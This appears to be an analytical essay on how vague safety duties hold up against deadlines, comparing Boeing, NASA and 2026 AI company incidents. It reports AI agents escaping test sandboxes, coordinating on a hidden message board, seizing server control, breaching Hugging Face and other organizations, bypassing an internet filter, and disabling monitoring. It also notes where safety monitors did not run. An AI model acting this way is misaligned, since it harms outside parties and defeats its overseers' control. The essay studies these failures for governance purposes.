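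Two conditions help explain why loose standards made some people careful and others lenient. The first is who reviews the judgment. Karim Jamal and Hun-Tong Tan found in 2010 that looser standards restrained financial managers only when the auditor also cared about the purpose of the standard. A reviewer who looks only for broken rules will find none under a loose standard. A later experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that the reviewer's incentives also matter.

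The second condition is whether people must give reasons, and to whom. In a 1999 review of research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think harder about a decision when they know in advance that they will have to justify it and don't know what their audience wants to hear. If they know what the audience wants, they tend to adopt its view. If they learn only afterward that they must explain themselves, they mostly defend what they have already done. A safety team should therefore write down its reasons before the release, for directors who haven't revealed whether they want to launch. Writing them for a chief executive who has already announced the date would do much less good.

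Chief financial officers work under securities regulators, outside auditors and shareholders who can sue. Safety teams at AI companies face few such checks, and testers have no professional license to lose. The result from Agoglia and colleagues supports building outside review of AI companies' judgments, but it gives only weak reason to expect loose duties to work well without that review.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

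Aviation has relied on delegated safety judgments for much longer than AI has. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft before airlines can fly it in the United States, lets some of the manufacturer's employees inspect and approve parts of the design on its behalf. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these people individually, but under the arrangement Boeing used from 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers. In 2020, a committee of the House of Representatives reported that Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, overseen by an FAA office of a few dozen people.

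The committee was investigating the 737 MAX, which had larger engines than earlier 737s. The engines changed how the plane handled in some maneuvers, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In the original design, MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. The pilots lost control, and 346 people died.

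Much of the certification depended on how dangerous an unwanted activation would be. FAA rules use fixed categories, from minor to catastrophic, and no single failure may be capable of causing a catastrophe. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a less serious category than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

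Boeing's staff also had to decide whether MCAS was a new function. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting that the committee obtained, they worried that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training. They proposed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and one of the employees who acted for the FAA agreed. Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions.

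Boeing had warnings that its safety staff were under pressure. In a November 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the FAA's representatives at the company who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent were worried about what would happen if they reported it. These answers don't prove that anyone approved an unsafe design, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to respond. But 29 percent is high for a system that depends on people speaking up, and it meant that managers couldn't take a lack of complaints as proof that nothing was wrong.

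Vague wording explains only part of this. The FAA's categories were far more specific than a duty to keep risk "acceptable", but Boeing still had discretion over which category applied and which evidence counted. AI companies have the same kind of discretion when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. More precise thresholds won't remove that discretion if the company's own staff choose the assumptions behind the tests.

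In 2020 Congress banned manufacturers from interfering with employees who act for the FAA and gave the agency more say in choosing them. An expert panel ordered by Congress reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the program and reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against these employees, but that managers could still do so through salaries and furlough rankings. A ban on interference is therefore not enough if managers still control pay, as Tirole's theory of collusion would predict.

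Delegation can work. The FAA and its predecessors have used some form of it since the 1920s, and no large American airline lost a passenger in a crash between early 2009 and early 2018. That record rests on well-understood technology, a long history of accident investigation and engineers with shared standards. Frontier AI lacks most of these. Boeing also needed a certificate that the regulator could refuse to issue. In the United States, an AI company's safety team usually judges a model that no official has to approve, so it may need more protection from its managers than Boeing's representatives had.

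### How NASA reversed the burden of proof

NASA had a formal process for deciding which dangers were an "acceptable risk", and its managers were supposed to launch a shuttle only after engineers had shown it was ready. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* examines how this process failed.

The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through their joints. The design allowed no erosion of these seals. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They studied the damage, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. Each time a later flight caused worse damage, they repeated the analysis and widened the range they considered normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She argued that the managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and didn't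 knowingly gamble with the crew's lives, so hiring more honest managers would not have solved the problem.

On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA to wait because the forecast was unusually cold. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the engineers had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". He had been unable to quantify his concern. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

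Better evidence was available that night, but nobody put it together. When managers compared temperatures, they looked only at flights with damaged seals, some of which had launched in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. A team might have found this pattern with another week, but Boisjoly and his colleagues had a few hours, and the shuttle would launch if they ran out of time.

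The burden of proof matters most when evidence is incomplete. Suppose a company will depart from its default only if reviewers are 95 percent sure it should. If the default is to wait, a model with a 30 percent chance of being dangerous stays unreleased. If the default is to launch, the company releases the same model. The two defaults lead to the same decision only when the chance of danger is below 5 percent or above 95 percent. In the invented case, the two testers probably can't reach either figure in a week, so the decision will depend on the default.

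NASA's managers reversed the burden of proof again in January 2003. A piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and engineers asked for photographs of the shuttle in orbit to check for damage. The board that later investigated the loss of the shuttle counted three requests, all unsuccessful. Managers wanted to know who had a firm requirement for the pictures, but the engineers could hardly prove the need without seeing the wing. The board's 2003 report described the engineers as "having to prove that the situation was unsafe". The foam had made a hole in the wing, and all seven crew members died when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1.

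Foam loss had also become normal. The shuttle's original requirements didn't allow debris to hit it, but foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights for which NASA had usable pictures. The managers were under pressure to meet a February 2004 deadline for a section of the International Space Station, and NASA had given some of them a screen saver that counted down to it. The investigators recommended a separate engineering authority to control safety requirements and any exceptions to them, with its own funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost.

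The pattern could easily recur at an AI company that releases a new model every few months. If staff see a worrying behavior and nothing terrible follows, the behavior can look less worrying next time. Past success is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight, but even if every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the first 24 would all be safe more than a third of the time. AI developers have even less reason to rely on past releases, because a new model may be able to do things that earlier ones couldn't.

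NASA's designs called for no erosion and no debris, so investigators could later see how far its practice had moved from its requirements. An AI company whose board asks only for "acceptable" risk has no such baseline, and its staff can gradually accept more risk without breaking any written requirement. The company could at least make the change visible by recording what it accepted last time and having anyone who wants to accept more explain why. But NASA's history suggests that records alone won't stop staff from accepting more risk, because its engineers documented each exception and kept flying.

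### Committees and procedures as evidence of compliance

Companies can also respond to a vague law by creating offices and procedures that make them look compliant. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without fully defining it. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. In a 1992 article based on a survey of 346 organizations, she argued that vague laws with weak enforcement encourage such structures because outsiders can see them, while managers keep much of their freedom to act as before.

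Edelman and four colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to treat the existence of a company's policies and procedures as evidence that it had complied, without asking whether they worked. Courts thus came to accept companies' own guesses about what the law required. Judges deferred in this way most often when the people suing had little power.

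Visible structures can be effective. In a 2006 study of 708 workplaces, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that employers who made particular people responsible for diversity increased the share of women and minorities in management more than those who relied on training. Likewise, a safety committee with its own staff and the power to delay releases differs from one that only receives a quarterly presentation, though both look the same on an organization chart.

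AI law could easily follow the same path. SB 53 requires a framework and an account of internal governance, both of which are designed to be visible structures. A judge who can't tell whether a safeguard is technically adequate may find it easier to ask whether the company had a committee and followed its process. That would reward developers for following procedure even if test results never changed their plans.

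The comparison has limits. Edelman studied hundreds of employers, and lawsuits brought mainly by individual workers. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a state attorney general can subpoena documents and hire experts, so judges may defer less than they did when a single employee sued a large company. But a weak safeguard against catastrophe may have no victims until it fails, so there may be no one to describe the harm as a worker who lost her job can. A court that wanted to know whether the committee affected decisions could ask how many releases it had delayed and on what evidence.

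## What staff at AI companies did when safety duties met deadlines

Much less is known about decisions at AI companies than about the Boeing and NASA accidents, whose investigators could read internal minutes and question witnesses. The evidence comes mostly from the companies themselves, former employees and newspaper reports, and most of it concerns OpenAI. It still includes several decisions in which staff had both a safety duty and a reason to proceed, and the outcomes varied.

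### The promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. Other teams wanted the same chips to train new models and run ChatGPT for paying customers, so giving chips to Superalignment left fewer for them.

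Although the promise gave a number, people could easily disagree about what the 20 percent was a share of. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by mid-2023, used that much in the first year, and doubled its use every year after that. Twenty percent of what it had at the start is 20 units, or five a year over four years. Someone who expected 20 percent of each year's use would expect 300 units over the same period, 15 times as much. By the fourth year, five units would be less than 1 percent of the company's use.

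Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people who knew the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting 20 percent. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its planned four years. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes Leike as writing that "safety culture and processes" had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety were still there in August. He described those who left as "individually giving up".

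Most of these witnesses had left or were unhappy, and OpenAI has never published how much computing the team received. But their accounts agree with one another, and the company could refute them by publishing that figure. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy would also expect this kind of promise to fail, because the executives who made it controlled the chips and the team could do little except complain or resign.

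### Testing GPT-4o in a week

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required staff to test new models for dangerous abilities and barred the release of any model that scored above "medium" with safeguards in place. GPT-4o was one of the first major models to go through this process. OpenAI launched it on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had squeezed the tests into one week, and that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. One unnamed person told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for employees. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough to complete the tests but that this wasn't the best way to do them.

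In the results OpenAI published in August, GPT-4o scored "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other categories, so the release complied with the framework. The framework defined which scores allowed a release but not how much time testers should get to look for problems, and the deadline reduced that time.

A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety after a short search. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden problem, and that testers would find it nine times in ten if they had six weeks but only four times in ten if they had one. If they find nothing after six weeks, the chance that the model has a hidden problem is about 1 percent. If they find nothing after one week, it is about 6 percent, though they would report "no problem found" in both cases.

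OpenAI's own staff confirmed the one-week schedule, which is good evidence that the company hurried. There is only weak evidence that hurrying did harm, and nobody has shown that a longer test would have stopped the release.

### Decisions before the Hugging Face attack

The attack in July 2026 is the best-documented case, and it followed at least four decisions by people. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. OpenAI describes in its technical report what its staff noticed beforehand and what they did about it.

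It is hard to say what instruction these people were following. OpenAI had a response plan for safety incidents, but after the attack it promised to define which behavior staff must escalate and to "clarify decision rights", including who may pause a test and who may approve restarting it. This suggests that staff's duties and authority weren't clear before.

The evidence of deadline pressure is also indirect. According to WIRED, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in July that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly. No published account shows that anyone told the people on call to hurry. They may have kept going for safety reasons instead, since ExploitGym helps the company decide which safeguards a model needs, and stopping it would have delayed safety work too.

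#### What people noticed and what they did

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages on an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that anyone stopped the work because of what the team saw.

On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious network activity. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using a shared server as a message board and as a route to other systems. They advised that stopping the test "was not required".

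The agents' activity crashed the server on July 4. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, canceled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, and on July 11 they started breaking into Hugging Face.

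OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The staff on call had identified the board eight days earlier. So the information didn't get from the people who investigated the alarm to the people who approved the repair.

Responders seem to have treated the episode as an ordinary security fault, the kind that can be fixed by closing a vulnerability and turning the server back on. But the agents were also looking for new vulnerabilities, and closing the old ones didn't stop them. OpenAI now says that such behavior doesn't always fit the usual incident categories and that recognizing it may take several kinds of specialist.

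OpenAI's earlier choice of where to run its monitoring software made the later decisions harder. The software reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, which it considered the riskiest activities, but the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it has expanded the system since the attack and had the benefit of hindsight, so the monitors it had in July might have done worse.

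ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of the 198 had no solution, which the test's designers hadn't intended, and nobody had removed them. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Checking all 198 would probably have taken less time than the investigation did.

OpenAI didn't realize for a week that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. After a new alarm on July 19, OpenAI's investigators found some Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled them because of the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI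 accidental attack*). OpenAI then stopped ExploitGym, and by July 25 it had halted all training and use of the main model involved.

#### How good the evidence is

OpenAI's account is fairly credible because it is detailed and includes facts that embarrass the company, though OpenAI chose what to include. OpenAI also published two slightly different judgments on the same day. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter public post says they "should have".

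Outside investigators confirmed what the agents did, but not the staff's actions. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records they read dated from July 7 or later. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, and they didn't see its technical report before it came out. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the advice of June 27 and the restart of July 7. Nobody has published who approved the restart or what that person knew.

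Critics judge the same facts more harshly. Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, and a fair judgment depends on how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless. An OpenAI employee quoted by Not For Private Gain said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This makes the advice of June 27 easier to understand, but it also makes the company's habits more worrying, because NASA's managers similarly got used to damage that hadn't yet destroyed a shuttle.

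#### Who bears the cost of stopping

Suppose stopping a test wastes $200,000 of computing and staff time, and an alarm like the one on June 27 has a 2 percent chance of leading to $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, so the company should stop the test. But 49 times out of 50, whoever stopped it would have wasted $200,000 for no visible reason, and colleagues would notice. A junior employee on weekend call might well let the test run.

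OpenAI now expects responders to pause work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alarms is false. They no longer have to prove danger, as Thiokol's engineers had to on the night before Challenger's launch. The rule also protects the person on call, who can cite it to justify a pause. But it covers only alarms classified as "most severe", and staff could come under pressure to classify alarms lower, as Boeing's did with MCAS.

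### Test accidents at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, that its models had broken into three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests, in incidents going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A Meta model also got into another company's systems during testing. Both companies meant to test hacking skills safely, but both relied on a test environment that wasn't sealed. Not For Private Gain attributes these accidents to configuration mistakes involving an outside vendor.

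Staff at Anthropic and Meta apparently assumed that the models couldn't reach the internet, and nobody checked well enough. No public account describes anyone at either company considering a warning and setting it aside. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, noticed the problem early, which ought to count in their favor, but their response didn't stop it. A company that never notices a problem has no record of ignoring it, so it can look better afterward than one whose monitoring worked.

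This comparison is tentative because Not For Private Gain is a critic of OpenAI, and the details about the other two companies come mostly from their own statements and press reports. No outside team has published an investigation of either company comparable to METR's.

### The pauses of August and September

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even during development. The company had strong reasons to continue development. Its competitors were releasing models, it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and any pause would delay expensive research.

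This time OpenAI read its duty strictly. It treated a model that might be Critical as if it were, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, it announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra tasks were still waiting for secure systems, and safety research would move to those systems first. Otherwise, the pause could have delayed the research needed to end it.

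OpenAI says the work came at "great cost" but gives no figure. It released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Since it hadn't published an earlier launch date, outsiders can't tell how much the pause delayed the model. Even Not For Private Gain accepts that OpenAI paused some of the work, and cites the pause as an example of the framework having an effect.

On September 20, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, in which agents had probed US government websites. In both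 accounts, an agent had left its permitted environment, as agents had in June. OpenAI had let the one test continue in June, but in September it stopped far more work. It promised to resume only when it was confident in its extra safeguards, so the company itself would decide when they were good enough.

Anthropic also slowed some of its work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, it said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. This is again the company's own account, published a month after Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins.

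#### GPT-6.1 Astra

Delaying a release usually hurts a company more than delaying an experiment, because customers and competitors notice. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI held it back because it missed the standard that Saachi Jain described without giving a number.

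This is the clearest public case of a vague standard stopping a frontier model's release, but an executive who cared only about revenue might have made the same decision. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it was giving up an improvement and not its only strong product. Releasing a model that exceeded its permissions would also have been embarrassing three months after the Hugging Face attack, whatever the safety team thought.

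### Moving the safety teams

During these events, OpenAI was changing who its safety teams reported to. Altman gave up direct oversight of them in March 2026. In July, Chen put them under Mia Glaese, whose role expanded from research and alignment to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left, and Jain replaced him on an interim basis. WIRED reported this on July 10, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began, but no published evidence connects the reorganization to the attack.

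Chen told staff that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics usually underrate the case for this. A safety team that sees a model only at the end can do little except approve or delay it, whereas one that helps design the training can prevent problems or fix them early, when it is easier. The events of May and June also suggest that information was getting lost between teams, and safety staff who worked closely with researchers might have heard about the message board sooner.

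A safety team inside the research division may find it harder to stop research. Glaese's division has to produce better models, and she now also oversees the people who may say they aren't ready. Managers who gain from a launch may influence the testers' pay and promotions, which is the arrangement Tirole warns about in his theory of collusion. Her dual role also fits awkwardly with the European Code of Practice, under which the executive who monitors systemic risk should not also run research. OpenAI could comply by giving the monitoring role to someone else.

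If ten serious problems arose in a year, a safety team integrated into research might catch eight during development and block one of the other two before launch. A separate team might catch only five early but block four of the remaining five, so each team would stop nine. The problem that got past the integrated team would probably be one its boss badly wanted to overlook, while the separate team would be more likely to fail because it couldn't block a problem in time. A company could try to get both advantages by putting most safety staff inside research and keeping a smaller group outside it with the power to stop a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has that power, but it has no known staff of its own.

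The evidence on the new structure is mixed so far. Jain was working under it when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the safety side can still win under this structure. But that was one decision made under heavy public attention, which is weak evidence of what will happen in a year with less public attention.

Frequent reorganization may do more harm than either structure. OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists more departures that year, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. People leave for many reasons, and some of them changed roles before leaving. But informal promises to a safety team depend on the people who made them, and a new manager may not know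 how much risk the last one refused to accept.

### Why some duties held

The cases differ in whether there had been a recent accident, whether the public was watching, and whether anyone had written down when to stop.

| Decision | Recent serious accident | Public attention | Written test for stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment's computing, 2023–24 | No | Little until leaders left | A percentage, with an unclear total | OpenAI reportedly gave much less |
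| GPT-4o, May 2024 | No | Little until after launch | Maximum scores, but no minimum time | Released on schedule |
| ExploitGym, June 27, 2026 | No | None | None published | Test continued |
| ExploitGym, July 7, 2026 | A compromised internal server | None | None published | Tests resumed after two days of repairs |
| Astra, August 2026 | Yes | Heavy | The Critical threshold | Some work paused |
| Training with tools, September 2026 | Yes | Heavy | None published for a pause this broad | Work paused |
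| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Heavy | None published | Release delayed |

Clear criteria seem to help, but they were neither enough nor always necessary. The Superalignment promise failed even though it contained a number, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without publishing a number. In August, the Critical threshold gave staff something definite to cite. OpenAI named both the threshold and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for slowing down, so nobody can tell whether the threshold alone would have been enough.

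Each time the company held back in these cases, a serious accident had recently happened and the public was watching, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The company went ahead with the July 7 restart after an accident that the public didn't know about, but that accident had also done much less harm. Accidents and publicity both make a pause easier to justify. Before July, an executive who stopped training would have had to explain the lost weeks to colleagues and investors, but afterward a second attack would have been harder to explain than a delay. Anthropic was also slowing some of its work in August, so OpenAI risked losing less ground to at least one competitor. If this explanation is right, the caution may fade as people forget the attack.

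Different people also made the decisions. On-call staff gave the advice in June, while the later pauses affected the whole company and must have involved executives, who can accept a large loss without asking permission. This is another reason to think the 30-minute rule matters, because it lets junior staff stop work without first having to persuade anyone.

Zico Kolter's testimony doesn't fit an explanation based only on accidents and publicity. In May 2026, before the attack, he testified about two formal requests to delay models, and the public hadn't heard of either delay until then. So OpenAI at least sometimes accepted a delay when nobody outside the company was watching. Both delays would probably still be unknown if Kolter had not been a witness in someone else's lawsuit.

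Public cases can seriously mislead outsiders about how often a safety team holds firm, because failures and refusals may not become public at the same rate. Suppose a team faces 100 hard decisions in a year, holds firm in 80 and gives way in 20. If outsiders hear about half of the failures and only 5 percent of the refusals, they will know of ten failures and four refusals, and conclude that the team usually gives way. If most failures do no visible harm, outsiders may instead hear about only one, while the company announces ten of the refusals. The same team then appears to hold firm in ten cases out of 11.

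Companies could reduce this distortion by recording every request for a delay when someone makes it, along with the answer. The record would still omit cases where a tester mentioned a strange result to her manager, saw his reaction, and decided not to ask for a delay.

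## How vague duties are enforced after something goes wrong

If a company goes ahead with a risky test or release and someone is harmed, a court or regulator may decide years later what "adequate" safeguards would have been. Legislators hope this prospect will make companies careful now, but the people choosing a launch date can only guess what that decision will be.

### Deterrence when nobody knows the standard

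Richard Craswell and John Calfee's 1986 paper *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* showed that uncertainty about what the law requires has two opposite effects. A company that takes too little care may escape punishment, which is a reason to take even less. But every extra precaution lowers the chance that a court will find fault, which is a reason to do more than the law requires. Which effect is stronger depends on how unsure the company is and how likely it is to be punished.

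A small example with assumed numbers shows both effects. Launching a month early earns a developer $100 million, so each extra week of testing costs it $25 million. Four weeks of testing is the right amount for the public, and is also the developer's best guess at what a court would require. If the developer tests less than the court would require, it has a 10 percent chance of being taken to court after an accident and losing $2 billion in penalties, legal costs and lost business, which makes its expected loss $200 million.

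The table compares a fairly clear standard with a very unclear one. The company is about two-thirds sure that the court would require three to five weeks under the first standard, and zero to eight weeks under the second. Both estimates follow a bell curve centered on four weeks. The total cost is the lost profit plus the expected loss in court.

| Extra weeks of testing | Lost profit | Chance of falling short, fairly clear standard | Total cost, fairly clear standard | Chance of falling short, very unclear standard | Total cost, very unclear standard |
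|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | Almost 100% | $200 million | 84% | $168 million |
| 2 | $50 million | 98% | $245 million | 69% | $188 million |
| 4 | $100 million | 50% | $200 million | 50% | $200 million |
| 6 | $150 million | 2% | $155 million | 31% | $212 million |
| 8 | $200 million | Almost 0% | $200 million | 16% | $232 million |

If the company knew the standard exactly, it would test for four weeks. If the standard were fairly clear, its cheapest choice in the table would be six weeks, because the two unnecessary weeks almost remove the risk of losing in court. If the standard were very unclear, its cheapest choice would be no extra testing, since even six weeks would leave a 31 percent chance of falling short of the standard. If the chance of ending up in court were 5 percent instead of 10, the company would do no extra testing whether the standard was fairly clear or very unclear.

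A legislature might respond by raising the penalty. In the very unclear case, doubling the $2 billion loss makes eight weeks of testing the cheapest choice, twice the right amount. Craswell and Calfee warned that penalties raised to make up for the chance of escaping them can overshoot in this way. Overshooting may be tolerable for a danger that could kill many people, because a few wasted weeks are a much smaller problem than too little testing. A clearer law would still be better, because it would bring the company closer to four weeks without a larger penalty.

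The $2 billion is the most doubtful of these assumptions. With the same 10 percent chance of punishment, SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one violation gives an expected penalty of $100,000, while launching a month early gains the company $100 million. Europe's maximum gives an expected penalty of $30 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue. A company that cared only about money would launch early in both cases, unless it also feared a court order or losing customers.

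### California's case against OpenAI

In September 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta said OpenAI could decide how to make ChatGPT safer for children. "We leave it to them for the how," he told The San Francisco Standard (*California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). The mandate was vague, but he warned that his office cared about the outcome and that consumer protection and criminal laws already applied. Fourteen months later, he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, again relying on general laws.

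The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two vague duties on its title page. One comes from the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies and continuing to test despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The other comes from public nuisance law, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

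The California Attorney General's Office also argues in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. Economists call such a cost an externality, and it is the usual reason for not leaving safety to a company and its shareholders.

Besides money, the state wants a court to order safer testing. Bonta has stressed that the Hugging Face incident was only one of 80 known incidents, but it's hard to tell from that number how serious the others were. International Business Times UK cautions that these weren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state disagrees and points to an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents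 hacking a software platform*).

#### How a court might count violations

Penalties for 80 incidents would be small, because the maximum is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. But a court could count misleading statements instead of escaped agents, which could make the total much larger. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, or $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising. The trial judge had counted about 275,000 violations, but the appeals court threw out the penalties for sales conversations because there was no evidence of what the salespeople had said.

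If a judge found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and imposed the maximum penalty for each, the total would be $2.5 billion per defendant. A 10 percent chance of that would outweigh the $100 million gain from an early launch. Such a large penalty seems unlikely, partly because judges can choose a lower figure. But nobody can reliably predict the penalty within a factor of a thousand, so OpenAI can't be sure how large it would be or what the standard requires.

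#### Which claim is easier to prove

The state's claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove than its nuisance claim. A judge only has to decide whether OpenAI's description of its safeguards was likely to deceive people, not what adequate safeguards are. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. It can contrast the company's assurances of constant oversight with its admission that its monitoring software wasn't running on the test that led to the attack. OpenAI could reply that its statements described its general practice, not every test, so the exact wording will matter a great deal.

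Public nuisance is more open-ended. The state has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, and Hugging Face is only one company. The state will presumably rely on the other incidents and on the risk to everyone who uses the internet, but a court may hesitate to call a risk a nuisance when most of the harm hasn't happened. American courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law reaches. California judges made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes because the companies had promoted it while knowing the danger. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend nuisance law to opioid marketing.

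The lead paint case helps explain why the state emphasizes what OpenAI knew. The complaint notes that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. According to the Associated Press, the state also cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring. These documents help prove that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Other developers may also conclude that a frank warning can be used as evidence against the company that published it.

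This is awkward because OpenAI had adopted a policy in September of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain" (Mint, *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*). A court could discourage voluntary disclosure less by treating it as a reason for a smaller penalty. The state would answer that OpenAI hasn't been frank enough. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times.

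#### The defense that everyone has this problem

OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models broke into outside systems. If the whole industry lacks a reliable way to contain its models, punishing OpenAI alone won't create one.

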